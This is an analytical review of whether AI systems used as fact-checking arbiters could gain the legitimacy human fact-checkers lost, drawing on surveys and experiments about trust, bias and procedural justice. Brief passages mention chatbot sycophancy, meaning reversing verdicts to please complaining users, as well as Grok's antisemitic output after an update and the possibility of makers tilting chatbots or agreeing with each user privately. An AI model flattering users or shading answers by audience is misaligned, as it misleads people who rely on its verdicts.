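# Whether AI arbiters can escape the legitimacy disputes that human fact-checkers faced

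## How professional fact-checkers lost acceptance, and what AI arbiters replace

Fact-checkers are journalists who compare public statements with the evidence and publish a verdict on whether they are true. The Duke Reporters' Lab (2023), which takes a yearly census of the field, counted 11 fact-checking sites in 2008 and 424 in 2022. From late 2016 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid some of these outlets to rate posts on its platforms, and showed posts they rated false to fewer people. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop doing this in the United States, saying the fact-checkers were politically biased. Meanwhile, people increasingly use AI systems to check what they read. As *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* points out, this reopens the question of who decides whether something is true.

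An AI arbiter is an AI system whose output people or platforms use to judge whether a disputed claim is true or a post may stay up. The hope is that people who reject human referees might accept a machine because it belongs to no party. But acceptance can mean several things. A verdict may be accurate or change minds, but neither guarantees the other. People trust a source when they expect its verdicts to be accurate and fair. They grant it legitimacy when they accept its right to decide, even if it decides against them. A football supporter, for example, can think the referee got a penalty wrong and still accept the referee's right to award it. Perceived bias is the belief that a source favours one political side, whether or not it does. Much of the dispute over fact-checkers confuses these ideas, usually by treating perceived bias as proof of inaccuracy.

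### From claim to verdict to reach

Many outlets follow much the same routine because they have signed the same code of principles, issued by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school. In September 2016, the British fact-checker Full Fact was one of two signatories in the United Kingdom, according to its *International Factchecking Network Code of Principles*. By early 2026, about 180 outlets had signed.

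Under the International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, an outlet should choose claims mainly by their reach and importance, without concentrating unduly on one side. Reporters then look for primary sources, check each key element of the claim against more than one named source, and try to contact the person who made it. The article has to present the evidence that supports the claim as well as the evidence that undermines it.

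Next, the outlet grades the claim. PolitiFact, an American outlet founded by the journalist Bill Adair, uses ratings such as "Mostly True" and "Mostly False". The Washington Post's Fact Checker column gave out Pinocchios, with more for worse falsehoods. The outlet then publishes the verdict and its sources in enough detail for a reader to repeat the work, and corrects the verdict if someone brings credible evidence of a mistake.

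That routine doesn't limit what anyone else can say or be heard saying, but Meta's programme added a step that did. PolitiFact's *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership* describes the process. Meta surfaced posts that might be false, sometimes grouped around an event such as an election or the COVID-19 pandemic. The fact-checkers chose among them by their own editorial standards, did original reporting, and rated the posts. When they rated one misleading or false, Meta reduced its distribution and notified people who had already shared it. Sceptics could ignore a critical article, but they could do very little about a ranking system that used the article as an input.

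### The end of Meta's American programme

Axios' *America's fact fight fades* (2025) recounts how fact-checking went mainstream and became politicised during the first Trump administration. Some conservative critics accused fact-checkers of avoiding inconvenient truths, and others called them propagandists. In 2020, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want the company to be "arbiters of truth", according to Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020).

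On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced in a five-minute video that Meta would drop its ten American fact-checking partners and move to something like Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write notes on posts and other volunteers' ratings decide which notes appear. Sanders and Catalanello (2025) reported the change for one of the outlets that lost the work, in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created" (quoted in Watt and Riedlinger, 2026, *The collapse of trust in facts*).

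That verdict is weak evidence of bias. Donald Trump was two weeks from returning to office, and *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) reported in the New York Times that Zuckerberg and other executives had been moving quickly to repair strained relations with conservatives. Trump and his allies said they were pleased. Among people who knew of the changes, 36% supported them and 32% opposed them, according to CivicScience's *Meta's content policy changes draw mixed reaction amid growing trust in social media*.

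The profession has shrunk slightly since then. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. More than 30 projects stopped in 2025 and only 10 began. In the United States, the number fell from 65 to 61 over that year, and The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years when its author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout.

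Money is the worse problem for fact-checkers. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on survey responses from 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of those that described their finances, 76% called themselves vulnerable or in crisis. More than a third had cut staff, yet 62% said their audience had grown. More than half had built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation, but the share expecting AI to take the lead within three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%.

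### What the surveys measured

The clearest figures on perceived bias come from a Pew Research Center poll reported by Walker and Gottfried (2019) in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*. In that poll, 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats, a large partisan gap of 41 points. But 89% of Republicans said the same of news organisations, so they thought fact-checkers fairer than the press in general. One poll also cannot show that acceptance declined. Most Republicans already saw bias little more than two years into Meta's programme, and it is quite possible that most of them always had.

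In a 2020 Pew survey, about 73% of Democrats approved of social media companies labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading, while 71% of Republicans disapproved, Roll Call reported. By April 2025, Pew was finding less support for policing information than two years earlier among both Democrats and Republicans, according to Axios.

Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info by social media companies* (2025) reports a survey of 1,003 adults taken days after Meta's announcement. The survey came closer to measuring legitimacy, because it asked whether it was acceptable for platforms to rely on independent fact-checking organisations to check posts containing unverified public health information. Agreement was 73% among Democrats, 62% among independents and 55% among Republicans. Support for the Community Notes model was lower, at 48%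 overall.

The difference between this 18-point gap and Pew's 41-point gap does not establish that the partisan divide has narrowed, because the later survey asked only about health, six years after Pew's, and used an online sample. The two surveys do suggest that a person can think an arbiter favors one side and still accept the need for one. If so, a poll showing that people consider an AI system less biased does not show that they accept its right to judge.

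### The charges and the replies

Critics have made five main complaints, and the fact-checkers' replies are not equally good.

The first concerns the choice of claims. An outlet could grade every statement correctly and still mislead by checking mostly one party's. The code forbids undue concentration on one side, and Adair has long maintained that news judgment drives PolitiFact's choices. In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) tested whether party affects which members of Congress PolitiFact checks. They counted how often it checked each member from 2018 to 2021, including the many it never checked. Earlier work had often looked only at politicians who had been checked, so it could not show who was left out. The researchers then estimated the effect of party while holding constant factors such as leadership posts, news coverage,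 social media following and the quality of the sites that members linked to.

Being a Republican made almost no difference, adding 0.03 checks a year (confidence interval about −0.09 to 0.16). Being a party leader added roughly two checks a year. A fifth of the members received 90% of the checks, and Senator Bernie Sanders received more than the combined delegations of 22 states.

This is a good answer to the charge in its crude form, but it covers only one outlet and leaves out presidents, about whom critics complain most. It also concerns only the number of checks, so it cannot show whether one party's statements get worse grades than they deserve. Greene and colleagues concede that fact-checkers leave themselves open to the accusation if they lack a systematic and transparent way of choosing claims. They suggest checking a random sample of politicians too.

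The second complaint is that grading is subjective. The reply rests on studies that compare two outlets' verdicts on the same claims. In the largest of them, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) scraped 22,349 articles from the American fact-checkers PolitiFact and Snopes. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* reports one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims, after adjusting for minor differences in rating. The verdicts conflicted because PolitiFact took "anyone" to mean "any American", according to the university's release, *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023).

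Before the adjustment, however, 228 of the 749 pairs (about 30%) had conflicting ratings, according to the paper's appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement* (2023). The outlets agree on whether a statement is true or false, but much less on the degree. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern when they compared The Washington Post and PolitiFact on Donald Trump's statements. The two outlets agreed moderately on how deceptive the statements were and never disagreed on the overall verdict.

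An older comparison by Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, found 77 statements that both PolitiFact and The Washington Post had checked. The two outlets gave the same rating to 49 and a close one to 22, according to the overview *Fact checking*. Critics have used the other six against fact-checkers. *Study Confirms Fact-Checkers Are In Fact Bad at Their Jobs*, on the site of the conservative commentator Dan Bongino, quotes Lim's example of a boast by Rick Perry, then a former governor of Texas, about 1.5 million new jobs. PolitiFact rated it "Mostly True". The Post gave it three Pinocchios, roughly "Mostly False", because its checker found an additional fault in how Perry had put the numbers together.

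Two things limit what agreement between fact-checkers can prove. The 749 matching claims were only about 6.4% of the 11,639 that Lee and colleagues compared, and the claims that two outlets both pick may well be the easy ones. More seriously, agreement won't reassure someone who believes that all fact-checkers lean the same way, because fact-checkers who shared a bias would also tend to agree.

That suspicion about the politics of staff and funders is the third complaint. On paper, the code does a lot to address it. It bars outlets under the editorial control of a state, party or politician, forbids them to support candidates or advocate policies, and restrains staff from airing views that would make the work look biased. Independent organisations must disclose every source that provides 5% or more of revenue. Outside assessors test applicants against 31 criteria. Replying to Zuckerberg in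 OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking as Silicon Valley prepares for Trump* (2025), Adair said Meta knew its partners had signed a code requiring them to be transparent and nonpartisan, and that it "has always appreciated the independence of fact checkers" until that morning.

Rules can govern what staff publish about their politics but not how they vote, and a disclosure page will not reassure a reader who thinks the whole profession leans left. Funding raises a different worry, that the outlets depended on the company whose posts they were rating. In 2025, Meta's programme still supplied an average of 34.3% of revenue across the organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed, down from 45.5% the year before.

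The fourth complaint is about fact-checkers' power over how widely posts spread, which critics usually call "censorship". Fact-checkers answered that "facts are not censorship", as Sanders and Catalanello reported. They have a point, since Meta designed and applied the penalty. But the outlets knew what a "false" rating would set off, and they took part. Even proof that every verdict was correct would not answer this complaint, because critics are disputing the fact-checkers' right to judge.

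The last complaint is that the appeals process is weak. Signatories must publish a corrections policy and tell readers they can report breaches of the code to the IFCN. But the policy may state that some complaints justify no response, and the outlet itself decides whether it has made a mistake worth correcting. A complaint to the IFCN concerns whether the outlet broke the code, not whether it got a particular verdict wrong. This seems the weakest of the five replies, since it offers little recourse to someone whose post has lost its audience.

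### Whether "discredited" is the right word

Fact-checkers are often called discredited, which can mean three different things. It can mean that many people distrust them, which surveys show is true of Republicans. It can mean that their verdicts have been shown to be generally wrong, which the agreement studies don't support, although they don't prove the verdicts accurate either. Or it can mean that the verdicts no longer affect people who distrust their source, which has been tested directly.

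Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, first built an eight-question scale of trust in fact-checkers and tested it on 1,000 people. Respondents further to the right trusted fact-checkers less. Among Republicans, those who knew more about how news is made and scored higher on a reasoning test trusted them even less, according to MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024). So ignorance of what fact-checkers do is a poor explanation for the distrust.

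The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) describes an analysis that pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants saw between 12 and 36 headlines, some true and some false. A random half of them, the control group, saw no warnings, while the others saw fact-checker warnings on most of the false headlines. In ten experiments people rated how accurate the headlines were, and in eleven they said how likely they would be to share them.

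| Effect of warning labels on false headlines | All participants | Those who most distrust fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in belief | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Reduction in willingness to share | 24.7% | 16.7% |

Distrust therefore reduced the labels' effect on belief by about half and their effect on sharing by about a third. The remaining effect was still substantial, and there was no sign of a backfire, in which a correction strengthens the false belief. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result from a smaller experiment with 216 people. The same corrections lowered belief in false headlines whether they were credited to an openly partisan "Blue Fact-Checker" or "Red Fact-Checker", including among people on the other side.

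Martel and Rand offer several explanations, two of which matter for AI. People may trust fact-checkers' skill but distrust their choice of what to check. Or Republicans may be using the survey question to signal loyalty, in which case polls overstate their distrust, and polls about AI could mislead in the same way.

The experiments have limits too. They put labels only on false headlines, so they didn't test whether distrustful people would resist a wrong label. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found in experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong that fact-checks could also make people warier of true information. And someone can stop believing a headline but still think that the people who labelled it had no right to. On this record, professional fact-checkers are better described as contested than as discredited.

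### Three kinds of AI arbiter

AI systems have taken over different parts of the fact-checker's job, so they don't all face the same complaints. When a user asks a chatbot such as Grok on X for a verdict, the user picks the claim, the chatbot researches and grades it, and the post stays where it is. An AI note writer drafts a Community Note, and human raters decide whether anyone sees it. A moderation system labels or removes posts for a platform, often before any person has looked at them, so its power is the closest to what people resented in Meta's programme.

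The five complaints carry over to these systems in altered form:

1. Biased choice of claims hardly arises when the user asks the question, but it returns in full when a system scans millions of posts and flags some of them.
2. Subjective grading does not go away, because a word like "anyone" is as loose for a language model as for a reporter.
3. The politics of staff and funders become the politics of the company that trains the model, of its owner, and of the text that the model learned from.
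4. Power over reach is slight for a chatbot's reply, depends on the raters for a drafted note, and is greatest for a system that removes posts.
5. Weak appeal may get weaker, since a person who loses needs somebody with the authority to reverse the verdict, and a chatbot's answer comes with no corrections desk.

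## Why people might accept a machine's verdict more readily, or less

A weak appeals process would matter less if people accepted a machine's verdict more readily than a human's. Several theories disagree about whether they would. Researchers developed most of them to explain forecasting, television news or the courts, so applying them to AI arbiters takes some guesswork. Most are also about trust or perceived bias, and only the theory of procedural justice is directly about legitimacy.

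### The machine heuristic

Readers rarely check how a source reached its verdict, so they rely on shortcuts. One is the machine heuristic, a set of assumptions about what machines are like. *The effects of AI attribution, source priming and story topic* (2025) traces it to work published in 2008 by S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State.

*Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) describes a positive and a negative form of the machine heuristic. The positive form is the assumption that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and the negative form is the assumption that they can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. The same person can hold both views, expecting a chatbot to have no party loyalty but also to miss a joke. *Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) presents a scale for measuring the heuristic, built from descriptions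 of machines that include "expert" and "fair" but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

Someone who rejects fact-checkers as partisan humans has an obvious reason to trust a machine more. Molina and Sundar showed 676 Americans a social media post and told them whether an AI, a human or both had flagged it as hate speech or suicidal content. Participants who distrusted other people trusted the AI more, as did conservatives, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*. Experienced technology users trusted it less, because they thought machines miss the nuances of language. These results offer some hope that AI can win over people who reject human referees, but the posts were not disputed political claims, and distrusting people in general is different from believing that fact-checkers favour Democrats.

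Whether people accept an AI arbiter may depend a lot on whom they already distrust. Araujo, Brosius and colleagues surveyed 6,643 people in ten European countries and found that those who trusted institutions more were also more positive about using AI to recommend news and moderate content, while those who trusted the media more were more negative about some uses of AI. If that pattern holds for fact-checking, a person who distrusts only journalists might welcome an AI arbiter, while a person who distrusts all institutions might see it as another institution to distrust.

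*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the two forms of the heuristic could also cancel out in fact-checking. Participants were more likely to think about a machine's lack of human judgment when it based its verdict on evidence than when it flagged suspicious wording. This is a problem for an AI arbiter, since most of its work is weighing evidence.

### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

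Research on advice has produced two well-known findings that seem to contradict each other. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them guess again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved:

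weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

In Logg and colleagues' experiments, people revised their guesses more after reading an algorithm's advice than after reading identical advice credited to other people. Someone who guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and changed the guess to 153 had moved halfway, which scored 0.5. The average score on this task was 0.45 for advice attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 for advice attributed to people. The scores were 0.37 and 0.21 when participants forecast the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when they predicted how one stranger would rate another as a date. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

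In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) examined why people often refuse to use statistical models, even though the models usually forecast better than people do. In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and used details from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. They could earn up to $10 for accuracy, and had to choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would count. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model had performed on 15 students, some saw how they themselves had performed, some saw both and some saw neither.

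People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. The same happened in three more studies, including two in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the experiments, 83% of those who watched both forecasters saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither forecaster perform and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Confidence in humans usually changed little after people watched them make larger mistakes. Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. When the task was to rank the 50 American states by air passengers, people who had seen neither forecaster perform expected the model to place about 30 states exactly right, but it placed only six.

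The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues note that people in the earlier experiments who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. So people tend to start with a fairly good opinion of the machine and lose that opinion when they see it make mistakes. Most chatbot users will see mistakes before long, so any advantage an AI arbiter starts with will probably shrink.

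Politics probably makes this aversion worse. In the forecasting experiments, the researchers revealed the right answer, so everyone could see who had erred. Nobody can do that in a political argument, and a person who is sure of a claim will take a verdict against it as the machine's mistake. Aversion could then build even against a very accurate arbiter, and fastest among the people it ruled against most often.

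Acceptance also depends on whose judgment the machine's verdict would replace. Logg and colleagues found that 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. A user whose own post is under review is weighing the verdict against their own judgment, with pride at stake as well. Experts were less receptive too. In a group of 70 national security professionals, most of the advice was ignored whatever its source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had the algorithm's advice.

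Researchers often suggest that acceptance also depends on whether the task seems objective. Earlier studies found that people preferred their friends' recommendations to a computer's for books, films and jokes. If the same applies to fact-checks, people should accept a machine's ruling on an unemployment figure more readily than its ruling that a statement is "misleading". But people still gave more weight to the algorithm when predicting romantic attraction, a highly subjective task. These preferences may be weakly held. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings, and that many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it.

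### Why the losing side may reject any judge

None of those forecasters had a side to defend, but people who dispute fact-checks usually do. Older research has examined how partisans see a source that is trying to be neutral. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) describes a study in which 144 Stanford students watched the same 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in refugee camps in Beirut. The students then rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7. Each side thought the coverage was slanted against it, an effect researchers call hostile media perception.

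Part of the disagreement was over what the programmes contained. Pro-Arab students recalled that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, and pro-Israeli students put the figure at 16%. But the two sides still disagreed about fairness after the researchers adjusted for these recollections. To people convinced that the truth lies almost wholly with their side, a balanced report looks biased because it gives the other side equal weight. The students who considered themselves best informed saw the most bias, which resembles the finding that Republicans who know more about how news is made trust fact-checkers less.

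The students also inferred the editors' politics from the coverage, and each side concluded that the editors personally leaned the other way. This seriously weakens the hope that a machine will seem neutral because it belongs to no party. A machine removes the objection if people reject fact-checkers because they think fact-checkers are Democrats. But if people infer this from verdicts that keep going against them, they will soon infer the same about a machine that gives the same verdicts. Vallone and colleagues expected their analysis to apply to sports referees and labour arbitrators as well as to the press.

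A reputation for balance may not help an AI arbiter much. Israel Hayom (2019) describes a study in which pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian students both named The New York Times as a balanced source, then changed their minds when they read its coverage of killings on each side. Hostile media perception seems to apply only to outlets that aim for balance, according to Newswatch's *Two views of the same news find opposite biases* (2006). An AI arbiter that presents itself as neutral is therefore especially likely to be seen as biased.

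Motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards the conclusion one already wants, leads to much the same prediction. Vallone and colleagues recall a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, which gave mixed results on whether it deters crime. Each side accepted the study it liked, found faults in the other study's method, and ended up further from its opponents than before. Someone who treats a verdict this way will look for a fault in the judge and can always find one, such as a journalist's voting record or a model's training data. Whether the verdict is labelled as human or machine should therefore make little difference to the losing side.

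This pessimism has limits. The tendency to see hostile bias has since turned up on issues such as abortion, immigration and elections, as Scientific American's *Why Is the Media Biased against Us, Not Them?* notes, but people feel strongly about these issues. Vallone and colleagues found no general tendency of this kind in pilot studies using articles about the 1980 presidential campaign, which they ran after the election, when few participants still cared much. Martel and Rand showed that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, so people who reject a judge may still be partly persuaded by its verdicts.

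### Procedural justice

If losers always rejected the judge, courts could hardly function. The psychologist Tom Tyler has spent much of his career on why people obey the law and accept decisions that go against them. His answer, the theory of procedural justice, is that they care a great deal about how the authority treated them, often more than about whether they won. Four things count most:

- voice, the chance to give one's side before the decision
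- neutrality, meaning that the authority applies the same rules to everyone and explains its reasons
- respect for the person and their rights
- trustworthy motives, the sense that the authority sincerely wants to do right by the people it judges

A machine can seem neutral because it can apply one written rule to millions of posts and give reasons every time. Participants in the forecasting experiments thought the model was better than humans at weighing information consistently. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that users preferred some explanation of a fact-check to none. But a machine can also apply a slanted rule consistently, so consistency alone does not make it neutral. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn against treating machines as unbiased versions of human decision-makers, because bias often persists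 in them.

Whether AI arbiters give people more of a voice is harder to judge. People can raise objections with a chatbot at any hour, which no fact-checking outlet can offer, and even a small say seems to help. In another Penn State experiment, participants who could add their own terms to an AI's list of words for classifying posts trusted the AI as much as a human editor. But being able to type an objection doesn't guarantee that it will be considered. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes finding false claims about herself in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. On Wikipedia she could have argued with human editors and appealed. On Grokipedia she flagged the errors to a chatbot, with no clear sign that her objections were being considered, and the corrections came about two weeks later.

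Chatbots can also yield too easily. Many tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. If an arbiter reverses its verdict whenever someone complains, it gives that person a voice, but the other side has no reason to accept the result.

Respect is partly a matter of manners, and chatbots are nearly always polite. It is less clear whether a machine's politeness makes people feel respected, because a court shows respect partly by having someone spend time on the case. Motives are the hardest of the four for an AI to supply. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* reports that people questioned an AI moderator more than a human one when a moderation decision was ambiguous. A user who wants to judge an AI arbiter's motives can only really ask about the company behind it.

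### Judging the machine by its maker

That company or its owner may have political interests. The journalists Charlie Warzel and Matteo Wong, quoted by the blogger AJ (2025), warn that a maker could subtly tweak any chatbot to favour one viewpoint, and that users have no control over this. If people judge an AI arbiter by its maker, it will seem neutral only while they don't know or don't care who made it. Similarly, in the study in Israel Hayom, students called one television report biased against them only after learning that it came from an Arab channel.

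The philosopher Dan Williams is more optimistic, according to a summary by the news site Hvylya. Williams argues that an owner can post falsehoods to loyal followers with few consequences, but a company that sells a chatbot competes for users of every political persuasion and will lose them if its answers are unreliable. His main example is Grok, which Musk has tried to steer away from what he considers progressive bias, yet its answers have stayed close to those of its competitors. When xAI updated Grok to be less politically correct, the chatbot produced many antisemitic posts, and the company had to reverse the changes and apologise.

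In *Pro-social media*, Matthews gives a technical reason to expect the same convergence. Companies train their models in similar ways on very similar text, so the models describe reality in much the same way and often keep doing so when users don't want to hear it.

Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, reply that the business model is changing. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were generating revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million. Advertising rewards a company for keeping people engaged, and flattery does that better than correction. Brady and Finkel also point out that researchers had specifically designed chatbots to challenge people in the experiments where they reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

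The weak point in Williams's argument is the inference that a diverse customer base leads to accuracy. Unlike a newspaper, which prints one edition for all its readers, a chatbot can give each user a different answer, so a company could please both parties by agreeing with each in private. The danger is smaller when the chatbot replies in public, because everyone sees the same verdict.

Even if Williams is right and there is reason to expect accurate verdicts, people may not accept them. Models that converge on expert opinion will often repeat verdicts that distrustful people have already rejected. Agreement between rival chatbots may reassure these people no more than agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes did.

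### Four rival predictions

The theories support four predictions about people who distrust human fact-checkers. On theory alone, a temporary gain in acceptance seems most plausible, because people often start with a good opinion of machines and political disputes quickly give them reasons to revise it. But more than one prediction could be right, since the same person might trust an AI's accuracy more than a journalist's and still deny that the AI has any right to judge.

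| Prediction | Reasons to expect it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain among distrusters | Positive machine heuristic; algorithm appreciation | Distrusters accept the same verdict more readily when it carries an AI label |
| No difference | Hostile media perception; motivated reasoning; positive and negative heuristics cancel out | Acceptance depends on which side the verdict favours, whatever the label |
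| Gain that lasts only until the AI is linked to a side | People judge the AI by its maker | The AI's advantage disappears when people learn who owns it or hear that it is biased |
| Loss | Negative machine heuristic; aversion after visible errors; lack of voice and trustworthy motives | Distrusters accept the verdict less readily from an AI, especially after a mistake or without an appeal |

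## Experiments that credit the same fact-check to an AI or a human

To test these predictions, researchers have to separate the effect of who did a fact-check from the effect of what it says. If people prefer a chatbot's fact-check to a journalist's, it may just be because the chatbot's is clearer. In a source-label experiment, everyone reads the same fact-check, and only the name attached to it varies. A computer assigns the names at random, so the groups should differ only in who they think did the checking. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

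### One experiment, step by step

Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* reports an experiment from September 2025 with 1,450 American Republicans. Hegemann, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, built a simulated feed resembling Facebook, in which invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Each participant saw 17 posts, 12 with misleading statements and five with true ones. Each misleading post was equally likely to carry a label from fact-checkers, a label from other users, a label from AI, or no label. Hegemann counted any like, share or comment as engagement.

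People engaged with 57.5% of the misleading posts that had no label. The AI label lowered that figure by 2.3 percentage points and the label from other users lowered it by 2.1. The fact-checkers' label lowered it by 1.0, which could have been chance. The 1.3-point difference between the AI and fact-checker labels was statistically significant. Hegemann had predicted the opposite, because in an experiment published in 2020 AI labels had made Republicans more willing to share false posts.

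These figures leave out 241 people who never engaged with any post. When Hegemann included them, the fact-checkers' label also lowered engagement, by 1.5 points, but the AI label still lowered it more. The AI label also did better after she weighted the sample to correct for its being younger and more female than Republicans in general.

The advantage looks fairly solid, but it is small. Replacing a fact-checker's label with an AI's would prevent about 13 engagements across 1,000 misleading posts. It is also only an advantage in behaviour. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased, but someone might also scroll past a labelled post to avoid looking foolish and still think the label unfair.

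### Evidence of a smaller partisan gap

Hegemann had no Democrats in her sample, so she couldn't measure a partisan gap. Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023) had 645 Americans read a social media post containing false information about either Democrats or Republicans, followed by a fact-check that corrected it. A label credited the fact-check to human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts and an AI together. Participants then rated the fact-check's credibility.

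People found the fact-check less credible when it defended the other party. This bias was significantly smaller when the label named an AI or a crowd, but it persisted when the label named experts, alone or with an AI. Human experts were still the most trusted source overall, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations.

That last finding complicates the good news, because a partisan gap can shrink without the losing side becoming any happier. Some invented ratings on a seven-point scale show how:

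| | Expert label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| People whose party the fact-check helps | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| People whose party it hurts | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Partisan gap | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Average rating | 5.25 | 4.8 |

In this example the gap has nearly closed, mostly because the winners' ratings have fallen. Whenever the gap and the average both fall, the winners' ratings must have fallen, but the losers' may have risen or fallen. Chung and colleagues' results seem to fit this pattern. Legitimacy depends on the losers' views, so a smaller gap is only indirect evidence of it.

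Moon and Kahlor's *Fact-checking in the age of AI* (2025) offers better evidence about the losing side. According to the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, participants read a false Twitter post in which a politician accused the opposing party of misconduct over climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19, such as hiding the dangers of nuclear waste. A fact-check then refuted the post, citing either human scientists or an AI. Partisan bias was smaller with the AI. People were more likely to call its fact-check objective, balanced and trustworthy even when it cleared the other party, and they put less trust in a story that suited their own party after the AI refuted it. Moon and Kahlor suggest that people see AI as objective but flawed, and that this unusual combination makes them stop and think.

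An earlier experiment, *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang, 2023), found less partisan bias when fact-checks of COVID-19 claims were labeled as coming from an AI or a consensus of users instead of experts. But Won-Ki Moon is an author of all three papers, so they are not independent confirmations.

Chae and Tewksbury provide an independent check with a much larger sample in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*. In three experiments, 3,978 people read fact-checks labeled as either human work or AI-assisted, meaning that an AI had written the fact-check or retrieved one written by humans. Fact-checks still helped people tell true claims from false ones when they knew AI was involved, even if they didn't particularly like AI beforehand. In some cases, Republicans also saw less political bias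 in a fact-check when they knew AI was involved.

A result that holds "in some cases" is weak, since three experiments offer several chances to find a difference. Chae and Tewksbury's firmer conclusion is that revealing the AI's role does not make a fact-check less persuasive, which is a more modest claim than that AI wins sceptics over. Neither kind of fact-check changed how participants felt about the politicians concerned.

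### Evidence of no advantage, or of one among progressives

Liao and colleagues found no such benefit. They randomly assigned 291 American adults to six combinations of source and explanation, with roughly 49 people in each. Participants saw headlines in simulated social media posts that either an AI or human fact-checkers had supposedly marked false. Some participants also saw the contrary evidence, some saw a warning about suspicious wording, and some saw no explanation.

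Penn State reports that people trusted the AI and the humans equally on average, which fits the idea that positive and negative views of machines cancel out. Liao thinks this is why studies that only measure which source people trust more get such inconsistent results. Participants trusted humans more to piece evidence together, although co-author Sundar says AI can be much better at this than people think.

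In *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?*, Wang and Ophir (2026) tested fact-checks of posts in which a political influencer attacked a news outlet, with 526 participants. Whether participants shared the influencer's political identity affected almost every outcome: how accurate they thought the post was, how credible they found the fact-checker, how much they trusted the outlet and whether they would share the post. Crediting the fact-check to an AI made it no more effective, even among people who strongly believed that machines are objective. If the machine heuristic works as its proponents suppose, those people should have been the most likely to prefer the AI.

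The partisan gap in the fact-checker's credibility narrowed when participants saw an explanation of how the checking worked. This fits procedural justice theory and means that a human outlet might win back some of the same people by explaining its methods better.

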